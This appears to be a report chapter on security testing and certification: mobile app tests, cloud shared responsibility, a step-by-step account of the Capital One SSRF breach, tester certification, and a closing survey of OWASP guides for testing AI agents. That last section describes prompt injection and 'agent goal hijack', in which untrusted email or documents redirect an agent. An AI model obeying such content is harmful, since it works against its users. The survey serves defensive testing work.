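The function that checks certificates in an app should raise an error when a certificate is bad. If the function is empty, it never raises an error, so the app accepts every certificate. A code search tool finds these empty functions, and an app that contains one fails the test.

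Each of the new tests sets out the steps to carry out, what to observe, and when the app fails. Someone still has to interpret the results, even in this simple example, because the demonstration's search rule matches every version of `checkServerTrusted`, including careful ones. Carlos Holguera, who co-chairs the OWASP project and works for the testing vendor NowSecure, therefore goes too far when he writes in *OWASP Releases MASTG v2.0* that there is "no interpretation required". The rule also can't answer Oberheide's objection, because it does not show whether the app ever runs the code. A tester can find that out by offering the running app a false certificate through a proxy.

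Holguera also calls the framework the only objective basis for comparing testing vendors. The framework lets buyers see which requirements a vendor's tool covers, but a tool can cover a requirement and still miss most of the flaws that violate it. Buyers would also need trials on apps with known flaws, like the 2010 trials in which web scanners performed poorly.

### XcodeGhost and Stagefright

In September 2015 researchers found malicious code, known as XcodeGhost, in dozens of apps in Apple's App Store, including a version of the messaging app WeChat. Later counts ran into the thousands. The apps' developers had downloaded Xcode, Apple's program for building apps, from Chinese file-sharing sites, which were often faster than Apple's servers. Without the developers' knowledge, someone had altered these copies to add XcodeGhost to every app built with them. The code collected details about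 the phone and could receive commands from the attackers.

Apple's reviewers had approved these apps. Even a careful review of the developers' source code would have missed the malicious code, because it was added only when Xcode built the app. Testers therefore need to examine the finished app, as OWASP's certificate test does. Apple removed the infected apps it knew of, began to block new ones that contained XcodeGhost, and told developers how to check that their copy of Xcode was genuine. Blocking XcodeGhost would not necessarily stop a similar attack that used different code.

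Stagefright, a group of flaws in the software that Android uses to play media, became public in July 2015. Joshua Drake of the security firm Zimperium had found that an attacker who knew someone's phone number could take over the phone with a video message, in some cases before the owner opened it. App developers could not fix the flaws because they were in the operating system. Google had fixes ready, but most phones received them only when the manufacturer, and often the mobile network, sent out an update.

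In August 2015 Google promised monthly security updates for its Nexus phones, and Samsung and LG announced monthly updates too. The security firm Exodus Intelligence showed that one of the first fixes was incomplete, because a malicious video could still crash a patched phone. Android also began to display the date of a phone's latest security patch, so employers could easily block phones whose patches were too old. Many older phones never received the updates.

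### What store review catches and misses

An app store stands between developers and users, and the web has no equivalent. Apple has reviewed apps before publication from the start. Google announced automated scans of its store in 2012 and added human review in 2015. Store review is good at catching known malicious code and obvious violations of the store's rules. If a problem is found later, the store can also withdraw the app for everyone at once, as Apple did after XcodeGhost.

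Reviewers are less likely to catch new malicious code, or apps that behave well only during review. In 2012 Oberheide and Charlie Miller showed that an app could detect Google's scanning system and hide its malicious behaviour from it. Reviewers also see little of what happens to data after it reaches the developer's server.

Ordinary mistakes also get past app store checks. In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (2021), Oltrogge and colleagues returned to broken certificate checks. Google had by then said that it blocked apps with this flaw, so they tried to publish some and found that Google Play did not block them effectively.

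Employers can also vet apps themselves. *Vetting the Security of Mobile Applications* (Ogata, Franklin and colleagues, 2019) revised SP 800-163, a NIST guide from January 2015. According to HSToday, the guide covers how to set up a vetting process, write security requirements, choose test tools and decide whether to accept an app. NIST's draft (2018) states the fairly modest aim that apps should meet the organisation's requirements and be "reasonably free from vulnerabilities". An employer can also judge risks that an app store cannot. For example, an app that copies the address book may be acceptable on a private phone but not on one that holds the names of police informants.

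### An optional independent test

An app store could require testing beyond its own review. Google founded the App Defense Alliance with three security firms in 2019 to keep malware out of its store. In 2022 the alliance introduced the Mobile Application Security Assessment (MASA), an independent test in which authorised laboratories checked apps against a set of L1 requirements from MASVS. According to Google (2022), apps that passed could show a badge in Google Play, and a public directory gave the date, the laboratory and a report of the test steps. Google later made the badge more prominent for VPN apps, which handle all of a user's internet traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *Play Store adds new badge to signal which Android VPN apps pass*.

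The alliance is now part of the Linux Foundation and maintains its own requirements, which still draw on MASVS. An outside body, TrustCB, verifies the laboratories' work, according to NowSecure, which is one of the laboratories. The test is now called the Mobile Application Profile. Leviathan Security's *App Defense Alliance Mobile Application Profile (MAP) assessment (previously MASA)* lists prices from $4,550 for a start within 30 days to $7,100 for a start within two days, each including one round of retesting.

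NowSecure describes the review as optional for Android developers and promotes it as a way to win more downloads. Few developers seem to have taken it up. The Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* reports that the alliance's new portal opened with 45 certified mobile apps and eight authorised laboratories, and mentions a planned assessment for AI. Google Play offers well over a million apps, although the 45 may not include every app that passed under the earlier scheme.

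Google could require the test for entry, much as the card companies required testing for anyone handling card data. At several thousand dollars per app, this would shut out many hobbyists and small firms. An optional badge would not exclude them, but it probably appeals most to developers who already take security seriously, and careless developers can skip it.

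## How did testing adapt when the system belonged to a cloud provider?

Amazon began renting out storage and servers over the internet in 2006, through what is now Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cloud customers run their programs on computers they have never seen, often on the same machine as other customers' programs. They can't take apart Amazon's data centres to test them, the way a mobile app tester can buy a phone and take it apart.

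### Who is responsible for what

Cloud providers split security work with their customers, an arrangement they call shared responsibility. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns security "of" the cloud to Amazon and security "in" the cloud to the customer. The exact division depends on the service. EC2 rents out virtual servers, several of which can run on one physical machine. S3 stores files in folders called buckets.

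| Task | EC2 (rented server) | S3 (file storage) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the buildings and hardware | Amazon | Amazon |
| Patching the server's operating system | Customer | Amazon |
| Patching the application software | Customer | Amazon |
| Deciding who may read the data | Customer | Customer |

Suppose a clinic keeps its patients' scans in Amazon S3 and someone there accidentally makes the bucket public. Anyone can now download the scans, even though Amazon has done its part.

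Under this arrangement, testers needed the provider's permission to attack its computers. Many of the weaknesses they were looking for were also in customers' settings rather than in code. The clinic had written no code, so a code review could not find the mistakes in its settings.

### Permission to test

A penetration test needs the owner's authorisation, and a customer cannot give it for a machine that belongs to Amazon. A careless test could also disrupt other customers, and Amazon's security staff might mistake it for a real attack.

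For years AWS therefore decided case by case whether customers could test. They had to request approval and wait for it before they could even run a scan, according to *AWS Increases Security Scan Freedom* by Auth0, an AWS customer. The security vendor Strobes puts the wait at two weeks. Microsoft stopped requiring prior approval for tests on its Azure cloud in June 2017. In March 2019, thirteen years after its launch, AWS gave customers standing permission to test eight of its services.

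The permission covers only the customer's side of the division. AWS's 2019 policy barred customers from testing Amazon's infrastructure or the services themselves. AWS also closes some services to testers altogether. AWS's *Load and penetration testing* excludes Amazon's call-centre product because of the risk of damage, and states that Amazon tests the product itself. Simulated denial-of-service attacks flood a system with traffic, and AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing* allows only approved partner firms to run them without asking first.

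Customers therefore have to rely on somebody else's tests for everything on Amazon's side.

### The Cloud Controls Matrix, STAR and FedRAMP

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit founded by security professionals and companies, started work in 2009. In March 2010 it published a list of cloud threats to raise awareness, and in April it published the first version of its Cloud Controls Matrix, a spreadsheet of security requirements for cloud services. The matrix links each requirement to the matching clauses in other standards, such as PCI DSS, so that a provider can reuse evidence it has already collected.

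In 2011 the alliance announced STAR, a public registry where providers post their answers to a questionnaire based on the matrix. One question was whether the provider regularly ran penetration tests on its infrastructure. At first, the answers were all self-assessments, so customers had to trust a provider's claim that it tested its systems. The alliance added independent audits in 2013 and has since extended STAR to AI.

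The US government went further by setting up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in December 2011, which began operating in June 2012. Until then, each federal agency had to do its own assessment of any cloud service it wanted to use. Under FedRAMP, an accredited outside firm assesses the service once, and agencies can reuse the results. Providers that want to sell to agencies have to scan their systems every month. If the data is at all sensitive, they also need a penetration test before approval and normally another every year after that.

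FedRAMP's 2015 guidance on these penetration tests sets out the routes an assessor has to try, including an attack from one customer's account on another's. That route matters a great deal in a shared system, and ordinary customers are not allowed to try it.

For cloud systems, unlike for web applications, the list of requirements and the mandate both came before the testing guidance. This was probably because large buyers were deciding whether to hand over their data. They couldn't inspect the provider's systems, so they first wanted commitments they could compare and an outsider to check them.

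### How a configuration check works

None of this helps with the clinic's public bucket, which is on the customer's side. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), another non-profit, publishes benchmarks, which are lists of recommended settings for common software. Each entry gives the reason for a setting and explains how to check and correct it. The first CIS benchmark for AWS accounts came out in February 2016, ten years after AWS launched.

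One of its rules concerns port 22, the network entrance that administrators use to control a server from a distance. The rule is that no firewall setting may open this port to the whole internet. A program can check it as follows:

1. It logs in to the customer's account with permission to read settings, and asks for a list of all the firewall rules.
2. In each rule it looks for port 22 together with the source `0.0.0.0/0`, which stands for every address on the internet.
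3. If it finds this combination, the check fails and the program reports the rule. Otherwise the check passes.
4. It repeats the check whenever someone changes a setting, or every few hours.

The program doesn't attack anything, so customers never needed Amazon's approval to run it. AWS settings have the same format for every customer, so one rule works for all of them, which was not true of the early tools Weissman described.

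Suppose an engineer opens port 22 one evening to repair a server from home and forgets to close it. A continuous check reports the mistake that same evening. With only a yearly penetration test, the port could stay open for most of a year. The check also serves as the retest, because it passes once the engineer closes the port.

But the check doesn't show what an attacker could do next. A penetration tester might find that the open port leads to a server with a weak password and access to the payroll, or that it leads to nothing useful to an attacker. Strobes similarly distinguishes tools that check settings from tools that work out how far an attacker could get with a stolen identity.

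### The Capital One breach

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, stole the data of about 100 million people from the US bank Capital One. The court documents describe the theft in unusual detail because Thompson had left the commands in a file on a public website.

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a server can hold. The server gets temporary credentials for its role from the metadata service, at the address 169.254.169.254. Only software running on that server can reach this address, so in 2019 the service did not require a password.

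The attack went through these steps:

1. **Finding a way in.** Thompson scanned millions of AWS addresses, according to Forrest (2025), in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson*, an appeal court's opinion. The scanner looked for web application firewalls with a configuration error that let commands from outside reach the server and run there.
2. **Getting the credentials.** The first command in Thompson's file obtained the credentials of the firewall's role. This was a server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to send a request on the attacker's behalf. The metadata service received a request from Capital One's own server and answered it.
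3. **Listing the data.** With these credentials, a second command listed more than 700 of the bank's buckets.
4. **Copying it.** A third command copied every bucket the role could read. Martini (2019), in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)*, the sworn statement of an FBI agent, dates the first copies to 22 March 2019.

The entry point was therefore a security product, of the kind that the card industry had accepted in place of code reviews.

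Capital One did not notice the breach for almost four months. On 17 July, a stranger emailed the bank's address for security reports to say that some of its data seemed to have leaked. The bank ran the commands from Thompson's file and found that they still worked.

The appeal court put the number of Americans affected at 98 million. According to the law firm Willkie (2019), Capital One's figure was about 106 million people in the US and Canada, and the data included 140,000 US social security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers. Thompson had also obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stolen data from at least 30 of them. In August 2020 the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined Capital One $80 million.

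Thompson's lawyers argued that the servers had authorised her by handing over the credentials. The trial court rejected this argument in its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022), because only a computer's owner can give authorisation. The court left open whether finding and first entering the misconfigured servers was alone a crime. A well-meaning outsider might therefore be able to report such a misconfiguration safely, but would risk prosecution by using the credentials to show why it mattered.

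### Would the tests then in use have found it?

A competent penetration test of that server would probably have found the way in. SSRF was a well-known technique, and Owl Cyber Defense's *Capital One as a Canary in the Cloud Coal Mine* reports that penetration tests apparently often found this combination of faults. That is a security vendor's impression. Thompson's results are better evidence, because one person with a home-made scanner found the same sort of opening at many organisations.

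Amazon's permission rules probably didn't keep Capital One from testing the server. AWS stopped requiring prior approval two weeks before the theft, and a customer as large as Capital One could have obtained approval earlier. It's not clear from the court papers whether anyone had tested this server. A yearly test would have missed the error if someone had introduced it after the test.

A configuration check would probably have done worse. The first fault was in the firewall software on Capital One's server, which a check of the AWS account's settings would not have covered. The role's permissions were visible in the account. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) explains that the role could list and read the files in any of the bank's buckets. But the CIS benchmark of the time warned only about policies that granted full control over everything in the account,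 so this role would have passed.

A stricter rule could have flagged this role, but someone would have had to decide which permissions a firewall needs. Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief security officer, wrote that the permissions were "likely broader than intended". According to Banking Dive, he believed that only customers really know what they intended. The web scanners of 2010 had the same difficulty with the coupon that worked repeatedly, because they could not tell whether the site's owner had intended that.

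Capital One had kept up with other companies in automated checking. Its engineers had written Cloud Custodian, a popular open-source tool for enforcing rules on cloud accounts, and released it in 2016. But the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before it moved to the cloud in about 2015, and that its internal auditors had missed "numerous control weaknesses and gaps". The auditors did raise some concerns, but the board did not make managers deal with them. The order does not identify these concerns, so we cannot tell whether dealing with any of them would have stopped Thompson.

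The bank could also have caught the theft on its first day. According to Martini, the firewall's role did not normally list buckets, but the bank's logs recorded it doing so several times on 22 March. An alert on that command could have exposed the theft, if someone had acted on it. The OCC's criticisms of the bank included its handling of alerts.

### What Amazon changed

Amazon at first held its customer responsible. Schmidt wrote in an August 2019 letter, quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He blamed the firewall error and the broad permissions, and argued that an intruder with that much access could have used other methods.

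Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, disagreed, and in an October letter they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon. They argued that Google had protected its metadata service against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft had done so since 2017, while researchers had been warning about Amazon's service for five years. Amazon called the letter baseless.

The next month Amazon released a second version of the metadata service, IMDSv2. In the first version, a program could get credentials with a single request:

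```
GET /latest/meta-data/iam/security-credentials/web-role
```

The second version requires the program to ask for a secret token first, and to include it in every later request:

```
PUT /latest/api/token
X-aws-ec2-metadata-token-ttl-seconds: 21600

GET /latest/meta-data/iam/security-credentials/web-role
X-aws-ec2-metadata-token: (the token)
```

The first request uses PUT, a method for sending data, instead of GET, which browsers use to fetch pages. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* reports that Amazon studied firewalls with this kind of error and found that the vast majority do not let PUT requests through. An attacker in Thompson's position would therefore usually fail to get a token. The service also refuses requests that carry the label many proxies add to forwarded traffic. The reply with the token expires after one step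 across the network, so it normally can't leave the server.

Amazon's announcement does not mention Capital One and describes the old version as "fully secure". That description is hard to reconcile with the new version's protection against the kind of firewall error that Thompson exploited. Schmidt was right that Capital One had made the configuration errors, but a safer metadata service would probably have stopped the attack despite them. The senators therefore had the better argument about the metadata service, though not about the permissions.

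The old version also stayed on by default, and customers were slow to switch, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration spotlight IMDS*. Amazon did not announce until November 2023 that new types of server would support only the second version, InfoQ (2023) reported, and customers could still turn the first version back on during the transition. AWS still warns that servers from before mid-2024 may be using the first version. The safe option had been just as slow to become the default for preventing SQL injection.

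Meanwhile, Amazon turned the lesson into a configuration check. Rule EC2.8 in its checking service checks whether servers require IMDSv2. It passes if the `HttpTokens` setting is "required" and fails if it is "optional". This rule could not have existed before the breach, because IMDSv2 did not exist yet. Configuration checks are good at stopping known mistakes from recurring, but someone has to discover those mistakes first.

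*Ensure that EC2 metadata service only allows IMDSv2*, a guide from the security vendor Plerion, calls other precautions, such as narrower roles, "band-aids" by comparison. That seems wrong about narrower roles. If Capital One's firewall had been unable to read the credit card applications, the applications would have been safe from anyone who stole its credentials by any method.

### FedRAMP 20x

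FedRAMP relied on documents and yearly assessments. A provider described its security in a plan that could be hundreds of pages long, and an assessor checked a sample of it. Approval often took more than a year. Cloud providers can change their systems many times a day, so parts of the plan could be out of date before an agency read it.

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a new route called 20x. It replaces much of the written description with a shorter set of security goals, called Key Security Indicators, and asks providers to show with automated checks that they meet these goals. Under the old route, for example, a provider would describe its policy for strong login protection, and the assessor would look at some accounts. Under 20x, a program can read the login settings of every account and report the result in a format that an agency's software can process. The provider runs these checks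 continually, and an independent assessor examines whether they measure what the provider claims.

Automated checks are a clear improvement for facts that a program can read from a setting. An agency can learn within days that a provider has switched off a protection, when before it might have waited for the next yearly assessment. But Capital One also had automated checks, and it lost data through a combination of faults that such checks were unlikely to detect. If agencies treated passing every check as a substitute for penetration tests, they would lose the people most likely to find the next such combination.

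FedRAMP began 20x with a pilot for low-risk services in 2025 and gave the first approvals that summer. A pilot for services with moderately sensitive data followed in November. Under the 2025 roadmap, both levels would open to providers generally during 2026, while the older route continued. FedRAMP planned a pilot for the most sensitive systems in 2027.

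## Did certifying testers, firms and products make security tests reliable?

Customers who can't judge a security test themselves rely on an outside body to approve whoever carries it out, which is why FedRAMP has accredited assessors and the card industry has approved scanning companies. Such a body can certify a person, a testing firm or a product. A person's certificate is evidence of knowledge or skill, and a firm's is evidence of qualified staff and sound procedures. Only a product certificate describes a particular test, because it records that evaluators examined one version of the product.

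### Certificates for people and firms

The main schemes for testers date from around the 2000s, while product certification is older. The exam formats below are those of 2016.

| Scheme | Began | Certifies | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book (US) | 1983 | Products | Security features, design and, for high ratings, resistance to attack |
| Common Criteria (international) | 1996 | Products | Security features and the evidence that they work |
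| CHECK (UK government) | By 2005 | Firms and people | Methodology, past reports, team qualifications |
| Certified Ethical Hacker, CEH (US) | 2003 | People | Knowledge, in a multiple-choice exam |
| CREST (UK industry) | 2006 | Firms and people | Firms' procedures and testers' skills |
| Tigerscheme (UK) | 2007 | People | Testers' skills, at three levels |
| Offensive Security Certified Professional, OSCP (US) | Late 2000s | People | Practical skill, in a virtual laboratory |

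A multiple-choice exam can show that a candidate knows what SQL injection is, but not that they can find it in an unfamiliar system. Interviewees told Knowles and colleagues that OSCP was becoming more popular with UK employers because of its rigorous laboratory exam. CEH still appeared often in job advertisements.

To join CHECK, a firm had to submit its methodology and examples of earlier reports, and employ at least one qualified team leader and one team member. The government once examined these testers itself on a practical "assault course". *Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, a 2015 white paper by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, reports that the government could not keep up with demand. CHECK then began to accept qualifications from CREST, Tigerscheme and a newer body, the Cyber Scheme. CREST also reviewed firms' methodologies,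 staff training and protection of client data, and required a complaints procedure that could lead to independent arbitration.

### The Orange Book's penetration tests

The Department of Defense (1985) reissued the Orange Book as a military standard two years after it first appeared. Its seven classes, from lowest to highest, were D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. According to Weissman, a product in one of the top three classes had to complete a penetration test without the testers finding a security flaw. Weissman also reported that 20 years of experience had shown the classes from C1 to B1 to be weak against attack.

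This pass mark is awkward because a weak team is more likely than a strong one to find nothing. The government partly addressed the problem by having its own evaluators run the tests, and a board of senior reviewers checked that evaluations were consistent with one another.

Officials and vendors also disagreed about when to test systems custom-built for the government. Officials wanted the penetration test before they accepted the system, so that the vendor would have to repair any flaws. Vendors objected that they could not price an open-ended test that somebody else ran while their own staff waited for it to finish. Weissman knew of no general solution. In recent contracts, the test had come before acceptance if the government was covering the vendor's costs, and afterwards if the price was fixed.

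### Keeping a rating after the product changed

An Orange Book rating applied to one version of a product. The next version was unrated, even if the vendor had released it to repair a flaw. Lipner recounts that evaluations were slow and expensive for vendors. Evaluators were also scarce. *Rating Maintenance Phase Program Document* (Bergendahl, Bottomly and colleagues, 1995), a manual for a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme, called it "both impractical and impossible" to repeat the evaluation for every new release.

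The NSA's answer was the Rating Maintenance Phase, which it introduced in 1989 for classes C2 and B1 and extended to the higher classes in 1992. It worked as follows:

1. During the original evaluation, the vendor wrote a plan for managing changes and named employees whom the NSA would train as security analysts.
2. These analysts examined every later change to the product and recorded why it did not weaken security.
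3. The vendor audited a sample of the records, and the NSA could carry out audits of its own.
4. For each release that was to keep the rating, the analysts defended a report before the board of senior reviewers. The NSA then decided whether to extend the rating.

For B2 and above, a second board reviewed planned changes in advance, and most changes required more penetration testing to rule out side effects. For instance, vendors often released a new version because the hardware had become faster. Faster hardware usually affected covert channels, which are hidden ways for one program to pass information to another.

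This was a sensible compromise, but it gave much of the evaluators' work to the vendor's employees, who were usually the product's developers. The NSA also never defined how much a product could change before it needed a completely new evaluation, and instead judged each case separately.

The Common Criteria combined American, Canadian and European rules for evaluating products, and became an international standard in 1999. Its certificates also apply to particular versions, so updates remained a problem. Penetration testing is often part of an evaluation. Some of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed praised the standard's thoroughness, but most thought it would be hard to use in the short tests that clients were ordering. It also requires a lot of information about the system, and is difficult to apply to a live, changing one.

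### What clients of certified testers received

Knowles and colleagues spoke to 54 people in 46 interviews for their UK study. Of these, 32 worked for testing firms, 15 were clients and nine represented bodies that set or enforced requirements, with two people counted in two groups. All but two of the people from testing firms were based in the UK, and 13 of the 22 testing firms were CREST members.

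Clients were often unsure what they were buying. Some firms exploited the flaws they found, while others only checked that a flaw was probably real, and both called their service a penetration test. Clients often could not tell firms apart, even some that had CHECK or CREST approval. One client complained that choosing a good tester took almost as much expertise as being one. Several clients who needed CHECK tests to use a government network believed that others deliberately narrowed the scope of their tests because the scheme penalised bad results.

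CHECK and CREST required firms to have a methodology, but did not require them all to use the same one. None of the testers followed a single published method. Half mentioned OWASP in general terms, and only three named its Testing Guide. Two firms with the same certificate could therefore test the same website quite differently.

The reports also varied. Clients' opinions ranged from "very impressed" to "atrocious", and one complained that reports were often little more than the output of Nessus, a vulnerability scanner. Larger clients, which usually had more IT staff, saw more variation than small ones, perhaps because they were better able to recognise a poor report. Testers from only six firms said they analysed the root causes of flaws, and testers from seven said they included a command or script that the client could use to reproduce a flaw. Without such a command or script, a client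 usually had to pay for a retest to find out whether a repair had worked. One tester called leaving this material out a "business decision".

Knowles and colleagues made three recommendations:

- Standards bodies should define terms such as "vulnerability assessment" and "penetration test", with a minimum level of service for each, so that clients can compare offers.
- They should publish guidelines for reports, covering root causes and consistent ways of scoring flaws.
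- They should explain to auditors how to use test results as evidence, especially in audits against ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security.

The study's conclusion that the main failures lay outside the hands-on testing should be treated with some caution. The researchers knew that testers were hostile to standards for the practical work, and designed the study to focus on the other stages. They collected opinions and did not check how many flaws testers missed, so the study could not provide the empirical review of penetration testing that they had found was lacking. They also worked in partnership with BSI, the UK's national standards body, which employed one of them and had an interest in new standards.

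### Certified scans of a deliberately flawed shop

Vulnerability scans are easier to measure because a researcher can order the same scan as any other customer. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, ordered scans from companies that scan online shops for compliance with PCI DSS. The card industry tests a vendor's scanning service before approving it and reviews the approval every year (PCI Security Standards Council, *Approved Scanning Vendors*).

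The researchers built an online shop called BuggyCart with 35 planted flaws. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the card industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those 29 to pass. The team ordered scans from six services, four of them approved. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what that service required and ordered another scan, until they had a certificate. They then counted the remaining flaws.

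| Service | Approved | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |

Services 1 and 4 got the same results because they used the same scanning system, though one cost six times as much. The cheapest approved service left fewer flaws than the most expensive one.

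Some of the failures were technical. BuggyCart had a SQL injection flaw in each of its two login pages, and no service found either. Service 2 did report a SQL injection, but it was a false alarm caused by the shop's currency menu, and the researchers had to change harmless code to get their certificate. But in the 2010 trial, all eleven web scanners had found the plain SQL injection in a login form. The card industry scanners may have missed the flaws because they work on live shops and have to avoid disrupting them. The PCI Security Standards Council told the researchers that this makes some flaws hard to find from outside.

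Other failures occurred because services were lenient about flaws they had found. All six noticed that BuggyCart's database was open to connections from the internet. The industry's guidelines advise failing a shop for this, but only services 2 and 5 did so. The other four listed it as a minor point and issued a certificate.

The team also wrote its own tool and used it to check 1,203 real websites that took card payments. It found at least one flaw that should have prevented certification on 86% of them. This is weaker evidence than the BuggyCart trial, because the researchers assumed but could not confirm that most of these sites had passed a scan. The 86% also includes flaws of very different severity. The most common, on 63% of the sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which an attacker could exploit only with some further work. A more direct danger, sending sensitive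 information over an unencrypted connection, affected 14%.

### Can an assessor's verdict be trusted?

Scans are only part of PCI certification. Large businesses also need a visit from a Qualified Security Assessor, who inspects settings and interviews staff. Businesses with fewer than about a million card transactions a year can usually complete a questionnaire instead. Rahaman and colleagues examined the longest merchant questionnaire and found that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of its 340 questions. For the rest, the card companies mostly rely on the merchant's honesty and competence.

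Heartland passed its assessment in 2008 while intruders were already in its network. Target, a US retail chain, was also officially compliant when thieves took the details of 40 million cards in 2013. These two cases show that a pass does not rule out a serious weakness, or even an intruder. Assessments may still have prevented breaches at other businesses, which would not have made the news. A fair test would compare breaches at similar businesses with and without a certificate. Rahaman and colleagues did not study the assessors, because that would have required the assessment firms' cooperation.

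### Why poor tests sell

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how bad products can drive out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. His argument also fits security testing. Suppose a thorough test costs a firm £15,000 to carry out and is worth £20,000 to the client, while a lightly edited scan costs £2,000 and is worth £4,000. If clients cannot tell the two apart and expect half the firms to be thorough, they will pay at most the average value, £12,000. Thorough firms would lose money at that price, so they leave the market or start selling scans. Once clients realise that only scans are left, they offer no more than £4,000.

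A trustworthy certificate could break this cycle by showing clients which firms are thorough. But it only helps clients who want a thorough test, and a business required by law or contract to pass a test may prefer an easy one. *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007) reported complaints that some merchants wanted PCI certification as cheaply and easily as possible. Jeremiah Grossman, whose own company was an approved scanning vendor, told Vaas, "The entire system seems to be set up not to find vulnerabilities." Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict vendor may lose customers who are tired of failing. Much of the harm from a lenient scan falls on cardholders and banks, who did not choose the vendor.

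Defenders of certification reply that it raises the minimum standard and makes testers answerable to someone. Some evidence supports the first claim. Most of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed, including clients, thought CHECK and CREST had made testing firms more professional. The approved services in the BuggyCart trial also did somewhat better than the two unapproved ones, but six services are too few for a conclusion, as Rahaman and colleagues warn.

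Accountability was weaker in practice. In 2016 government reviewers read CHECK reports and raised any problems with the firm or its client. They also audited two reports a year from each firm, but the firm chose which two. CREST did not audit reports. Even a careful reviewer cannot tell from a report which flaws the tester missed. The PCI Security Standards Council told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warned or removed scanning vendors after feedback from their customers, but a merchant who got its certificate easily has little reason to complain.

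Many participants in the UK study wanted an independent body like the medical regulators that can take away a doctor's right to practise. Support came mainly from managers. Testers feared that such a body would also end up controlling who could do security research.

Certification probably raised the minimum level of skill, but the schemes mostly examined testers and their paperwork, and seldom checked how many flaws a test had missed. Certifiers could check this by secretly ordering tests of systems with known flaws. The BuggyCart scans cost $1,198 in fees, partly because of free trials, but an equivalent check on human testers would cost far more. Buyers would also need to see the results. Some scanning vendors forbid customers to publish comparisons, so Rahaman and colleagues withheld the names of all six services, and merchants can't tell from the paper which one left seven flaws and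 which left 25.

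## Which standards and guides now exist for testing AI agents?

Several awareness lists and testing guides now exist for AI agents. Most come from OWASP, which wrote the equivalent documents for web and mobile applications. The agent documents differ in what they cover. Testing a language model on its own can show whether an attacker can get it to write something harmful. But a tester also needs the agent's tools, permissions and mailbox to find out whether a stranger's email can make the agent send out the user's bank messages.

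These are the main documents ("LLM" stands for large language model):

| Document | Publisher | Date | Type | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | 2023, third edition August 2026 | Awareness list | Applications built on language models |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | December 2025 | Awareness list | Agents |
| Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide | Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP's AI Exchange | May 2025 | Testing guide | Agents |
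| AI Testing Guide | OWASP | November 2025 | Testing guide | Applications, models, infrastructure and data |
| AI security testing | OWASP's AI Exchange | Undated web page | Testing guide | Models, applications and agents |
| Agent Control Standard | Zenity, now OWASP | May 2026 | Control standard | Agents |

### The awareness lists

Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared practitioners' ranking of the risks with a record of thousands of real incidents. According to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026), prompt injection would not have made the list on incident counts alone. Its first place therefore rests on expert judgement. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That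 is plausible, but the count would also be low if specialists overestimated the risk, or if victims classified successful injections by their results, such as data leaks.

"Excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third. An application has this weakness if it has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. For example, an email agent that only needs to summarise and answer messages should not be able to delete them. The role assigned to Capital One's firewall had much the same problem. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity said that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

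OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agents on 10 December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and the reviewers included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The first entry is "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker uses untrusted content, such as a document or an email, to change what the agent is trying to do. Other entries include tool misuse and abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. As with the web Top 10, testers have to work out the procedure and the pass mark themselves. OWASP also offers FinBot, an application on which testers can practise attacks safely.

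### The testing guides

OWASP released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. Its leaders are Matteo Meucci, who led OWASP's web testing guide for many years, and Marco Morana. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its category for young projects.

The AI guide identifies its tests in the same style as the web guide. The test for indirect prompt injection, for example, is AITG-APP-02. The files OWASP has published for the AI guide contain 32 tests: 14 for applications, seven for models, six for infrastructure and five for data. Some cover problems well beyond security, such as biased content and users relying too heavily on AI.

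Only one of the 32 test titles, AITG-APP-06 "Testing for Agentic Behavior Limits", mentions agents. Several other tests also apply to agents, including those for indirect prompt injection and for plugins that exceed their boundaries. No title mentions an agent's memory or messages between agents, so testers may need another guide for those.

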